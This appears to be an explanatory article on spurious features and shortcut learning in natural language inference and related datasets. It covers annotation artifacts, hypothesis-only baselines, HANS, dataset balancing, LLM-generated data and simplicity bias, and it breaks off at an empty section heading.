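# Whether spurious features in language datasets share a common mechanism and transfer across domains

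## What a spurious feature is and what it means for one to transfer

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers use the task to test how well language models represent meaning.

A system can do fairly well without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of test pairs in SNLI and 53.9% in MNLI, two standard datasets where always giving the most common label would score about 35%. Part of the reason is that negating a statement is a quick way to make it false, so negation words are especially common in hypotheses labelled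 "contradiction". Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains a negation word, but that answer is wrong when the premise entails the negated hypothesis, as "The shop is closed" entails "The shop is not open".

A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that correlates with the label in a dataset but does not by itself determine the label in the task. The word "not" in that story is one, and anyone can find it without a model by counting how often it appears with each label. A *shortcut* is a rule a trained model has learned that predicts the label from a spurious feature. It causes errors only on examples where the rule fails, so a model can use one for years without visible error if every test resembles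 the training data. A dataset can also contain a spurious feature that no model learns to use.

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the same distinction between data and model. They call a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and they say a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the word "not", which is relevant to whether two sentences conflict. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use a wider test and count a feature as spurious if it is not enough to determine the label, even where the right answer depends on it. The wider test is better here because the narrower one would exclude negation and word overlap,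 the two most familiar cues in inference data.

A correlation can be spurious no matter how strong it is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing the phrase "nobody is" had the contradiction label. That correlation is still spurious because the phrase doesn't make a hypothesis a contradiction. For example, "The pool is empty" entails "Nobody is in the pool".

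*Reliance* is how far a model's predictions depend on a spurious feature, and only an experiment on the model can measure it. Gururangan and colleagues tested it indirectly by splitting the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, a neural network that reads both sentences, scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, which is probably right, though the hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues. A more direct test is a *challenge set*, a collection of examples built so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer.

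Most of the features that researchers have studied fall into three families.

A *lexical cue* consists of particular words, or of words shared between two parts of the input. "Not" is the standard case.

A *syntactic cue* is a feature of sentence structure, such as a recurring sequence of parts of speech. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The artist slept", which is a complete clause of the premise. In the MNLI training data, they counted 1,004 pairs where the premise entails a complete phrase taken from it and 58 where it does not, so training on MNLI encourages a model to answer "entailment", which is wrong here.

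A *social cue* is information about people, such as a group name, a dialect or the stated opinion of the person asking. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8.00% of all comments in a dataset of 1.8 million online comments were toxic, compared with 28.38% of those referring to homosexual people. These rates describe the dataset. The paper also reports evidence about a model, a deployed toxicity classifier tested on simple template sentences. Given a random toxic sentence about other groups and a random harmless one containing the word "homosexual", the classifier gave the toxic sentence the higher score only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

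### A worked example

Suppose that two invented inference datasets, A and B, hold 1,000 hypotheses each, and that 200 hypotheses in each contain "not".

| | Contradiction | Other label | Share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with "not" | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| A, without "not" | 260 | 540 | 32.5% |
| B, with "not" | 70 | 130 | 35% |
| B, without "not" | 280 | 520 | 35% |

The *odds ratio* measures how strongly the word and the label are associated. In A, the odds of contradiction are 140 to 60 when the hypothesis contains "not" and 260 to 540 when it doesn't, so the odds ratio is (140/60) ÷ (260/540), or about 4.85. In B, it is (70/130) ÷ (280/520), which is exactly 1, so the word carries no information about the label. The odds ratio is one measure of *predictivity*, which is how well a feature predicts the label in the training data.

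Percentages alone are a poor basis for comparing datasets because they depend on the mix of labels. If dataset A had twice as many contradictions, both with and without "not", the share of contradictions among hypotheses containing "not" would rise from 70% to 82%, but the odds ratio would not change.

A model that has learned the rule "if 'not', answer contradiction" from A would be right on 70% of the "not" examples in A. It would be right on 35% of those in B, making 130 errors out of 200.

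People would disagree about whether this shortcut transfers, depending on which of two things they meant by "transfer". *Recurrence* means that the same correlation between feature and label is present in two datasets. *Carry-over* means that a model trained on one dataset applies its shortcut to inputs from another, whether or not the correlation holds there. Between A and B there is carry-over without recurrence, which is the harmful combination. There can also be recurrence without carry-over. A third dataset, made up of legal contracts, might have the same odds ratio as A, 4.85, but the model trained on A might treat "not" in a contract quite differently from "not" in a caption.

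Recurrence can be measured from counts in the two datasets alone. Measuring carry-over requires running the model trained on A on examples from B and looking at its answers, which are more informative than its accuracy. A model that did the task perfectly would label 70 of B's 200 "not" hypotheses contradictions, while one that always applied the rule would label all 200 that way. A real model would fall somewhere between, and its distance from 70 is a rough guide to how much has carried over. When the correlation recurs in B, carry-over is hard to detect, because using the shortcut and understanding the sentences mostly lead to the same answers.

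The distinction also matters for any *hierarchy of shortcuts*, a stable ranking of shortcuts by how much models prefer them or how widely they transfer. Ranking shortcuts by recurrence could produce a very different order from ranking them by carry-over.

Real datasets show milder versions of both patterns. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that 58.4% of SNLI examples with a negation are contradictions, against 33.3% by chance. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) gives 48% for MNLI. About a third of all pairs in each dataset are contradictions, so the odds ratios are just under 3 for SNLI and about 2.5 for MNLI. These figures are rough because the two works may count negation differently, but the correlation clearly recurs. It does so even though negation is much more common in MNLI, where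 Williams and colleagues found it in 31% of development examples, against 5% in SNLI.

*Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes a dataset closer to dataset B, with inference pairs made by converting questions and answers about films. In its ranking of words by their association with each label, negation words no longer stood out among the pairs without entailment.

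### How the models learn, and from which datasets

Most of the models in this research learn in two stages. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues, describes both. In *pretraining*, a model's parameters are adjusted on a very large body of unlabelled text so that it can do something like fill in missing words. In *fine-tuning*, training continues on a much smaller labelled dataset, such as pairs of sentences labelled by whether one entails the other, until the model can perform the task of predicting those labels.

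A model needs labels to learn a shortcut such as "not means contradiction", so it would normally learn it during fine-tuning. Pretraining still matters, because it determines what the model can already recognise when fine-tuning begins. Du and colleagues cite a comparison in which one pretrained model, the base version of RoBERTa, was around 20% more accurate than another, BERT, on a challenge set for word overlap. Pretraining also matters for transfer, because two models fine-tuned on different datasets often start from the same pretrained parameters, and what they have in common may come from pretraining.

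Five datasets come up again and again.

**SNLI** (Stanford Natural Language Inference) contains 570,152 sentence pairs. To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed about 2,500 online workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers therefore knew each hypothesis's label before they wrote it.

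**MNLI** (also MultiNLI) is a broader successor by Williams and colleagues, with 433,000 pairs. They kept the three-sentence method but drew the premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. Only five genres appear in the training data, so the other five test how well a model performs on genres it wasn't trained on.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set that McCoy and colleagues built for models trained on MNLI. It tests three rules, each a special case of the one before. The first, a lexical cue in the sense used above, is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The second, which depends on word order, requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of those words. The third, which is syntactic, requires it to be a complete phrase in the premise's grammatical structure. For each rule,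 they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though it contains every word of that hypothesis.

McCoy and colleagues ran four models on HANS. All four were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment, but they mostly scored below 10% when it was not, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every example wrong when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object.

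A low score on HANS shows that something is wrong with a model, but it probably overstates how much of the problem is reliance on word overlap. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on two sets of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. It scored 56.2% on the pairs from HANS and 93.6% on the pairs from MNLI. The gap was wider for BERT-base, which scored 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, and a model may get these wrong whatever it has learned about overlap.

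**SQuAD** (Stanford Question Answering Dataset) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had workers read a paragraph, write questions about it and highlight the answers, so every answer is a stretch of the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". They urged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph, which should reduce word overlap between question and passage but can't remove it.

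**CivilComments**, the source of the social cue above, is a dataset of comments from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten people rated the toxicity of each comment, and more than 100 rated some. For 450,000 comments, raters also marked which groups the comment mentions. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models that face data unlike their training data, uses a version with eight identity groups. On that version, a standard model reached 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% on the subgroup where it did worst. Unlike SNLI and MNLI, CivilComments contains no text written to fit a label.

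### Three meanings of "common mechanism"

Spurious features can share a mechanism, first, in the sense that the same process put the correlations in the data. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the overlap rules have such a common cause. They found few counterexamples to the rules in MNLI, despite its variety of genres, and conjecture that any crowdsourced inference dataset would make a model likely to learn them. But the process need not involve crowd workers. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do tend to be near water) from those that sampling introduces (only the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature). The link between group names and toxicity may partly exist in the world, since Borkan and colleagues note that the groups their classifiers treated worst are also frequent targets of abuse online. If "not" predicts contradiction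 because annotators were in a hurry, and "gay" predicts toxicity because people insult gay people, the two correlations have no common cause.

The phrase can also refer to a common preference in learning. On this reading, the origin of a correlation hardly matters, because training favours certain kinds of features, such as those with high *availability*, which a model can easily extract and use. Results on HANS hint that what is learned depends partly on the model. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on the same MNLI pairs. SPINN, which takes the grammatical structure of each sentence as part of its input, did markedly better than two of the others on the rules about runs of words and complete phrases.

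Or the same few components inside a neural network may carry out several shortcuts, so that disabling those components would weaken all of those shortcuts together.

Any of these can hold without the others. For example, crowd workers in a hurry may insert "not" to make a false sentence and delete words from the premise to make a true one. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. The two cues would then have the same cause, but a model can spot "not" by reading the hypothesis alone, while it has to compare the hypothesis with the premise to spot overlap, so quite different parts of a network could detect them.

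A common preference could also operate on features that have no common cause. Joshi and colleagues added two exclamation marks to MNLI hypotheses so that 90% of the examples with them were neutral. These marks didn't come from annotators' habits, so if a model picks them up as readily as it picks up "not", the explanation has to lie in how the model learns.

Shared components may be weak evidence about shortcuts. A part of the network that detects negation could contribute to one bad rule in natural language inference and another in film reviews, but a model that handled both tasks properly would also need that part.

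## The view that shared data-collection practices are the common cause

One explanation for recurring shortcuts is that dataset builders recruit similar workers and give them similar instructions, so the workers settle on the same tricks, such as negating a premise to contradict it or reusing a passage's words in a question about it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) surveys criticism of machine-learning datasets and traces many shortcuts to assumptions in task design and to underspecified instructions.

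Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns *annotation artifacts*, and they found apparent traces of the instructions in SNLI. The guidelines gave workers a sample caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", with three model answers. The true one was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the false one had the pets on a couch. In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. Workers also found their own tricks for writing contradictions, such as using "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo, or "cat", which contradicts the many captions about dogs. Length also helps predict the label, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or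 fewer are entailed.

The link to the guidelines is plausible but circumstantial, because nobody collected a second version of SNLI with a different sample caption. A collection with many outdoor photos of dogs would produce some instances of "animals outdoors" whatever the sample caption.

The view predicts that a spurious feature will recur where two datasets share a collection protocol and disappear where they don't, even if the texts are about the same things. Researchers can test this on other datasets.

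### Ten datasets built in three ways

Researchers call a classifier like Gururangan's, which never sees the premises, a *hypothesis-only baseline*. The amount by which it beats always guessing the most common label shows how much the hypotheses alone reveal about the labels. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained one on each of ten datasets, which they grouped by how the data was made. For *elicited* datasets, workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label. For *judged* datasets, people labelled existing pairs, usually made by a program. For *recast* datasets, a program converted data from another language task.

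| Dataset | Construction | Pairs | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 35 |
| MNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 7 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
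| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 21 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 4 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

(The MNLI figures are for development data, the others for test data.)

SNLI has the largest gain, as expected under this view, but SPR's gain matches MNLI's even though no worker wrote SPR's hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction. The four datasets with no gain are also the only four with 10,000 pairs or fewer. On those, the classifier gave the most common label every time, possibly because it had too few examples to learn anything better.

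For each word, Poliak and colleagues calculated the share of hypotheses containing it that have a given label. Of the ten words they list for contradiction in SNLI, three are about sleeping and four express negation or absence ("Nobody", "no", "alone", "empty"), all with shares above 80%. MPE also draws on captions of Flickr photos, but its builders made hypotheses by simplifying existing captions and asked people for labels afterwards. The words listed for contradiction in MPE have shares between 50% and 67%, and they include "sitting", "woman" and "boy" but no negation. MPE's smaller size is unlikely to explain this contrast, since small samples tend to produce more lopsided words by chance. The two datasets therefore have different cues despite covering the same kind of photo, and the obvious difference between them is who wrote the hypotheses and whether they knew the label when writing.

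The hypotheses in SPR and FN+ do reveal labels, but by other means. SPR hypotheses are sentences like "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", and a classifier can judge many of them from the noun. FN+ hypotheses come from automatic word substitution, and a wrong substitute often makes the sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found 88% of the first group grammatical and 20% of the second. Changing the protocol seems to have replaced the cues with different ones.

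The SICK dataset is a problem for the version of this view that blames hurried workers. Its builders used rules to alter existing sentences, yet earlier research cited by Gururangan and colleagues found that negation and word overlap were highly predictive of its labels. A rule that inserts "not" does the same thing as a worker who is short of time, so the pattern may recur because negation is the easiest way to make a sentence false.

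### Habits of one worker and habits of all

If workers' habits create spurious features, some of those habits should be specific to individual workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such habits in MNLI and in two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Only 84 people wrote the 5,457 questions in OpenBookQA, 132 wrote the 11,096 in CommonsenseQA, and 380 wrote the 402,517 MNLI pairs used in the study.

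They first gave BERT the writer's identifier along with each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, though that gain could be due to chance. They then trained BERT to recognise the five most prolific writers from their text. It did this well for CommonsenseQA and poorly for MNLI.

The last experiment bears most directly on transfer. Geva and colleagues held out all the examples written by a group of five less prolific writers, trained a model on everyone else's, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five such groups in each dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on the unseen writers' examples than on the random split. On MNLI, it was at most 5 points lower and sometimes higher.

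Geva and colleagues tested whether some people write harder questions. They held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of that person's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the two question-answering datasets rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not have happened if the questions were inherently hard, but accuracy on MNLI barely changed.

One person's habits could explain a cue that works in only one dataset, but not a cue that recurs in datasets other people wrote. MNLI's hypotheses can be used to predict the label fairly well but reveal little about who wrote them, so its cues must mostly come from habits that many workers share. Shared instructions are an obvious source of such habits.

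### Competency problems

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) turned this reasoning into a statistical model. It starts from the claim that no single word should carry information about the label. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader works out the verdict from how the words combine. The paper calls a task a *competency problem* if all labels are equally likely given any single feature. By this standard, every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. The standard describes what a test of understanding should look like, so "amazing" can still be a sensible clue for someone who only wants to sort reviews.

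They next model the bias of the people who build a dataset. Suppose a person draws examples from an unbiased source for a task with two labels, positive and negative. If a negative example contains the word "amazing", the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Of 100 examples with "amazing", 50 are positive and 50 negative. If r is 0.5, the person keeps all 50 positive ones and about 25 negative ones, so about two thirds of those kept are positive. In general, the positive share is 1/(2 − r), which rises from one half when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1.

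Gardner and colleagues use the model to describe the outcome of many different biases, not how anyone really works. Collecting more data by the same procedure leaves the share at 1/(2 − r), so a larger dataset doesn't weaken the artifact. Adding workers helps only if their biases are unrelated. Personal quirks average out as the pool grows, but a bias that everyone takes from the same instructions, common usage or social prejudice does not.

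The third step is a test for whether a word's association with a label is too strong to be chance:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p0 is the share expected without bias. With three equally common labels, p0 is 1/3.

If a word occurs 300 times and half of the examples containing it are contradictions, the numerator is 0.50 − 0.333, or 0.167, and the denominator is √(0.222/300), or 0.027, so z is about 6.1. If a word occurs 30,000 times and only 34% of the examples containing it are contradictions, the numerator falls to 0.0067, but the denominator also falls, to 0.0027, so z is about 2.4. That would pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 1% level, which requires 2.33, even though the word raises the chance of a contradiction by less than one percentage point.

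Gardner and colleagues set a stricter threshold for SNLI because they were testing 28,000 words at once. They divided the 1% significance level by 28,000, which raises the required z to about 5. The word with a share of 0.34 would need to occur roughly 125,000 times to reach that. A very large number of words still passed, many of them too weakly associated with a label for earlier methods to detect. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

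Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up such faint cues. They took the 50 words with the highest z for each label and the 50 with the lowest, and fed them one at a time to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on SNLI. The average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the test shows a leaning in the model but not how it treats the word in a sentence.

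The test is easy to misuse for questions about recurrence, because z depends on both the strength of an association and the frequency of the word. A word with a contradiction share of 0.50 has a z of 6.1 in a dataset where it occurs 300 times and 1.9 in one where it occurs 30 times. It would count as an artifact only in the first, though the bias is identical. The formula also treats occurrences as independent, and Geva's results suggest that they aren't, since one person may have written hundreds of them. A high z also doesn't show whether a correlation came from the instructions, the way people use the word everywhere, or something else.

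Changing the collection procedure gives better evidence about where artifacts come from. Gardner and colleagues examined two existing datasets in which people had made small edits to earlier examples and recorded the new label. Under their model, edits should change the label about half the time to remove artifacts. For the typical word in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 43% of the edits it appeared in changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions showed a significant bias. For film reviews from IMDb, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had as many artifacts as the originals.

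### When language models write the data

Many dataset builders now get text from language models instead of crowd workers, so researchers can keep the protocol and change the writer. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers, along with a third of SNLI's training captions. Each model produced 133,629 training pairs. They also made a dataset with Google's PaLM 2 but set it aside because they disagreed with too many of its labels.

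Labels were far easier to predict from the model-written hypotheses than from the human-written ones. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the three datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. A much simpler classifier limited to ten words scored above 60% on each of the three, while the same method on SNLI barely beat always guessing the most common label. The main reason appears to be repetition. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption about something else, and Mistral wrote about people sitting on a bench similarly often.

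As in human-written data, entailed hypotheses used vague words such as "person" and "activity", neutral ones added motives and relationships, and negation words marked contradiction in some of the sets. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on the GPT-4 data, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. So the correlations it had learned from human writing also appear in GPT-4's writing, where they are stronger.

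This is the best support for the view so far. The writers changed from people to language models and the cues largely survived, which suggests that the cues come from the task and its instructions. Some cues even match the sample answers in the prompt: "There" marks entailment in the GPT-4 and Mistral data, and "Someone" and "catch" mark neutral hypotheses from Llama. But Proebsting and Poliak varied only the writer and not the instructions, so they couldn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the task. Anyone asked for a false caption may describe a different activity, however the request is worded. The models may also have seen SNLI in pretraining, but copying is unlikely to fully explain the cues. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same captions, and a manual review of thousands of examples suggested that they weren't paraphrases.

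A language model that writes an entire dataset is like a single annotator, with no one else's quirks to average out its own. If many builders use the same few models, those quirks could produce recurring features that human-written datasets lack. Proebsting and Poliak found signs of this. Their hypothesis-only classifiers, trained on one language model's text, did much better on another model's text than on the human-written SNLI. Crowdsourcing no longer guarantees human text either. They cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on one summarisation task had probably used a language model. The three models they tested date from 2023, and later ones may repeat themselves less.

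Machine writing produced such cues before chatbots existed. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) searched ten datasets for words and other simple features that predict the answer. It found more of these features in SWAG, whose text came from an older kind of language model, than in the other nine datasets combined.

### The limits of balancing

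If data-collection practices cause spurious features, better practices should prevent them. Dataset builders have tried to balance their data by adding examples that offset a correlation or by deleting examples that are easy for a model to classify. But deletion can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

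Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of balancing is right. They use four training examples to show what happens when there is too little. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner's standard. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" means positive and get "not very good" wrong. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well.

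Balancing pairs of features can, however, remove the signal a model needs to learn the task. Suppose the label is 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they match. Neither digit predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding an example with the opposite label for each combination, which leaves nothing to learn. Likewise, if the builder of a language dataset balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, no combination would predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and keep the signal.

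They also doubt that anyone should want it. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader without further context does well to assume so. Such default assumptions correlate with labels because of how the world is, and models could not learn them from a dataset that removed those correlations. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they consider balancing desirable though still limited. Their argument weakens the collection view as a complete account, because many correlations would survive a perfect collection protocol. It does not affect the view's main claim about cues like "sleeping", which nobody would defend as knowledge about the world. Distinguishing the two kinds of correlation requires knowledge of the subject matter, a conclusion they attribute to Jacob Eisenstein's analysis of the same year.

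Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter their data more aggressively and larger models soon solve the filtered datasets. The best score on HellaSWAG, a filtered dataset of everyday situations for models to complete, rose from 47% to 93%. They attribute the rise to models finding increasingly subtle correlations. The scores alone can't establish this, because models that understood more would also score higher.

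### Strong cues that models leave unused

Models do not necessarily use the artifacts in their training data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether one model did. They chose SNLI examples that a simpler classifier had labelled correctly, mostly from the hypothesis alone, so that artifacts were likely to be present. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. In one hypothesis, a girl rides her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which makes the hypothesis a contradiction, and the new premise puts her in the Sahara, which makes it an entailment.

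A model that relied entirely on the hypothesis would have got all of these wrong, but RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible changes of label. The exception was the change from neutral to entailment, at 42%, so the cues typical of neutral hypotheses may be harder to override. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only baseline is a warning, but not proof, that a model is ignoring the premise. The model probably learned to use the premise because doing so improved accuracy. In their experiments, the hypothesis alone gave 70% accuracy on SNLI, and both sentences together gave 91%.

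That result doesn't hold everywhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the same idea to more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data. In another example, two models ignored social cues even though the correlation was strong.

Even within one dataset, models don't seem to use cues in proportion to their strength. Huang and Zhu scored each cue by how unevenly labels are distributed among the examples containing it, then compared a model's accuracy on test examples with and without the cue. In MNLI, "no" and "nothing" both scored 8.98, and "never" scored slightly higher at 10.4. RoBERTa was 10.6 points more accurate on examples with "never" than on those without it, but the difference was only 3.3 points for "no" and 4.3 for "nothing". For BERT, the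 differences were 9.9, 1.2 and 5.1 points, respectively. These differences are only a rough measure of how much a model relies on a word, since sentences with "never" may be easier. But all three words entered the data through the same protocol and probably for the same reason, so if models rely on them to such different degrees, the cause must be the words themselves or how the models learn.

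## The view that learning itself favours the same features everywhere

The unequal reliance on "never" and "no" suggests a second explanation for recurring shortcuts, based on how models learn. When several features predict the label, a model learns to rely on the one it can extract most easily. Dataset builders have different habits, but most people train similar networks with similar methods, so their models keep relying on the same features.

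The best reason to take this view seriously is that models often use a worse feature when a better one is available. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives word overlap as an example. In the MNLI training data, 90% of the examples with lexical overlap are entailments, so a model that predicts entailment whenever it sees overlap gets the other 10% wrong. BERT should be able to do better, because other researchers have recovered who did what to whom from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy. Yet HANS showed that a fine-tuned BERT still follows the overlap rule when a hypothesis swaps the subject and object. The way people collected MNLI can explain why the rule works so often, but not why a model relies on it instead of using the better feature.

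### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones, or instead of them. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews the evidence for it. In one experiment, networks first learned something close to a linear rule and added complexity later. Another found that most parameter settings that fit the training data well correspond to simple functions, so a training run is more likely to end at one of them.

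The bias is often useful, since a simple rule that fits the examples is usually more likely to work on new ones than a complicated rule that fits them equally well. It causes trouble when the simple rule is a shortcut. Paren summarises 2020 work by Shah and colleagues, which found that networks could rely on the simplest feature alone, and that the bias could hurt performance on new data even when the simpler feature was less predictive. Pooling the answers of several networks, a common remedy, helped little.

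Researchers don't agree on what "simple" means. Some count the straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between two classes. Others measure the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature, how easily a linear classifier can read it from a network before training, or the length of the shortest computer program that could compute it. Paren expects these measures to correlate in practice. That is plausible for extreme cases, but the measures could rank a close pair such as "not" and word overlap differently. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which models learned a shortcut that was not inherently easier than the intended rule.

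### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoided the problem by measuring how much a network uses a feature beyond what its predictivity justifies. They built artificial datasets that let them set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has one of two labels and two hidden numbers, one for a core feature and one for a spurious feature. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time. A fixed procedure turns the two numbers into a list of 100 values, the network's only input. Multiplying one feature's contribution to that list by a larger constant makes the feature more available without changing its predictivity.

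Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier might make some use of the spurious one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the spurious feature was right only 85% of the time but its contribution was 64 times as large as the other feature's, the networks still relied on it too heavily, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias.

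They also derived the trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer of a standard nonlinear type. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ

where a is the size of the feature's contribution and μ rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The weaker predictor therefore dominates once its contribution is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as large. If the two features are equally predictive, the more available one always wins. The proof depends on several approximations, though, and it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

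Linear models may still pass through a phase of relying on the spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a toy dataset where the core feature is always right:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. To receive more weight at first, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature if α is 0.9, and more than 2.5 times as strong if α is 0.7. The condition follows from the first step of training, which increases the weight on each feature in proportion to its side of the inequality. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a linear model would eventually drop the spurious one, but training may stop before then.

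None of this evidence comes from language. Hermann and colleagues used lists of numbers, pictures of circles and squares, and photos of birds and faces. In pictures, availability has an obvious physical counterpart, since their network favoured whichever object covered more pixels. An equivalent is hard to find in text, where models use "not" even though it is one short word among many.

The photo experiments also show how easily the argument can become circular. A network classifying birds relied on the background more than the background's predictivity warranted, and Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background was more available. They then supported this by shrinking the background or removing its colour, which made the network more accurate on birds in unusual settings. Without a check like that, the claim that models use the more available feature would be true by definition.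 To predict how much a model will rely on a feature, researchers need a measure of availability that isn't inferred from that reliance.

### Extractability measured by description length

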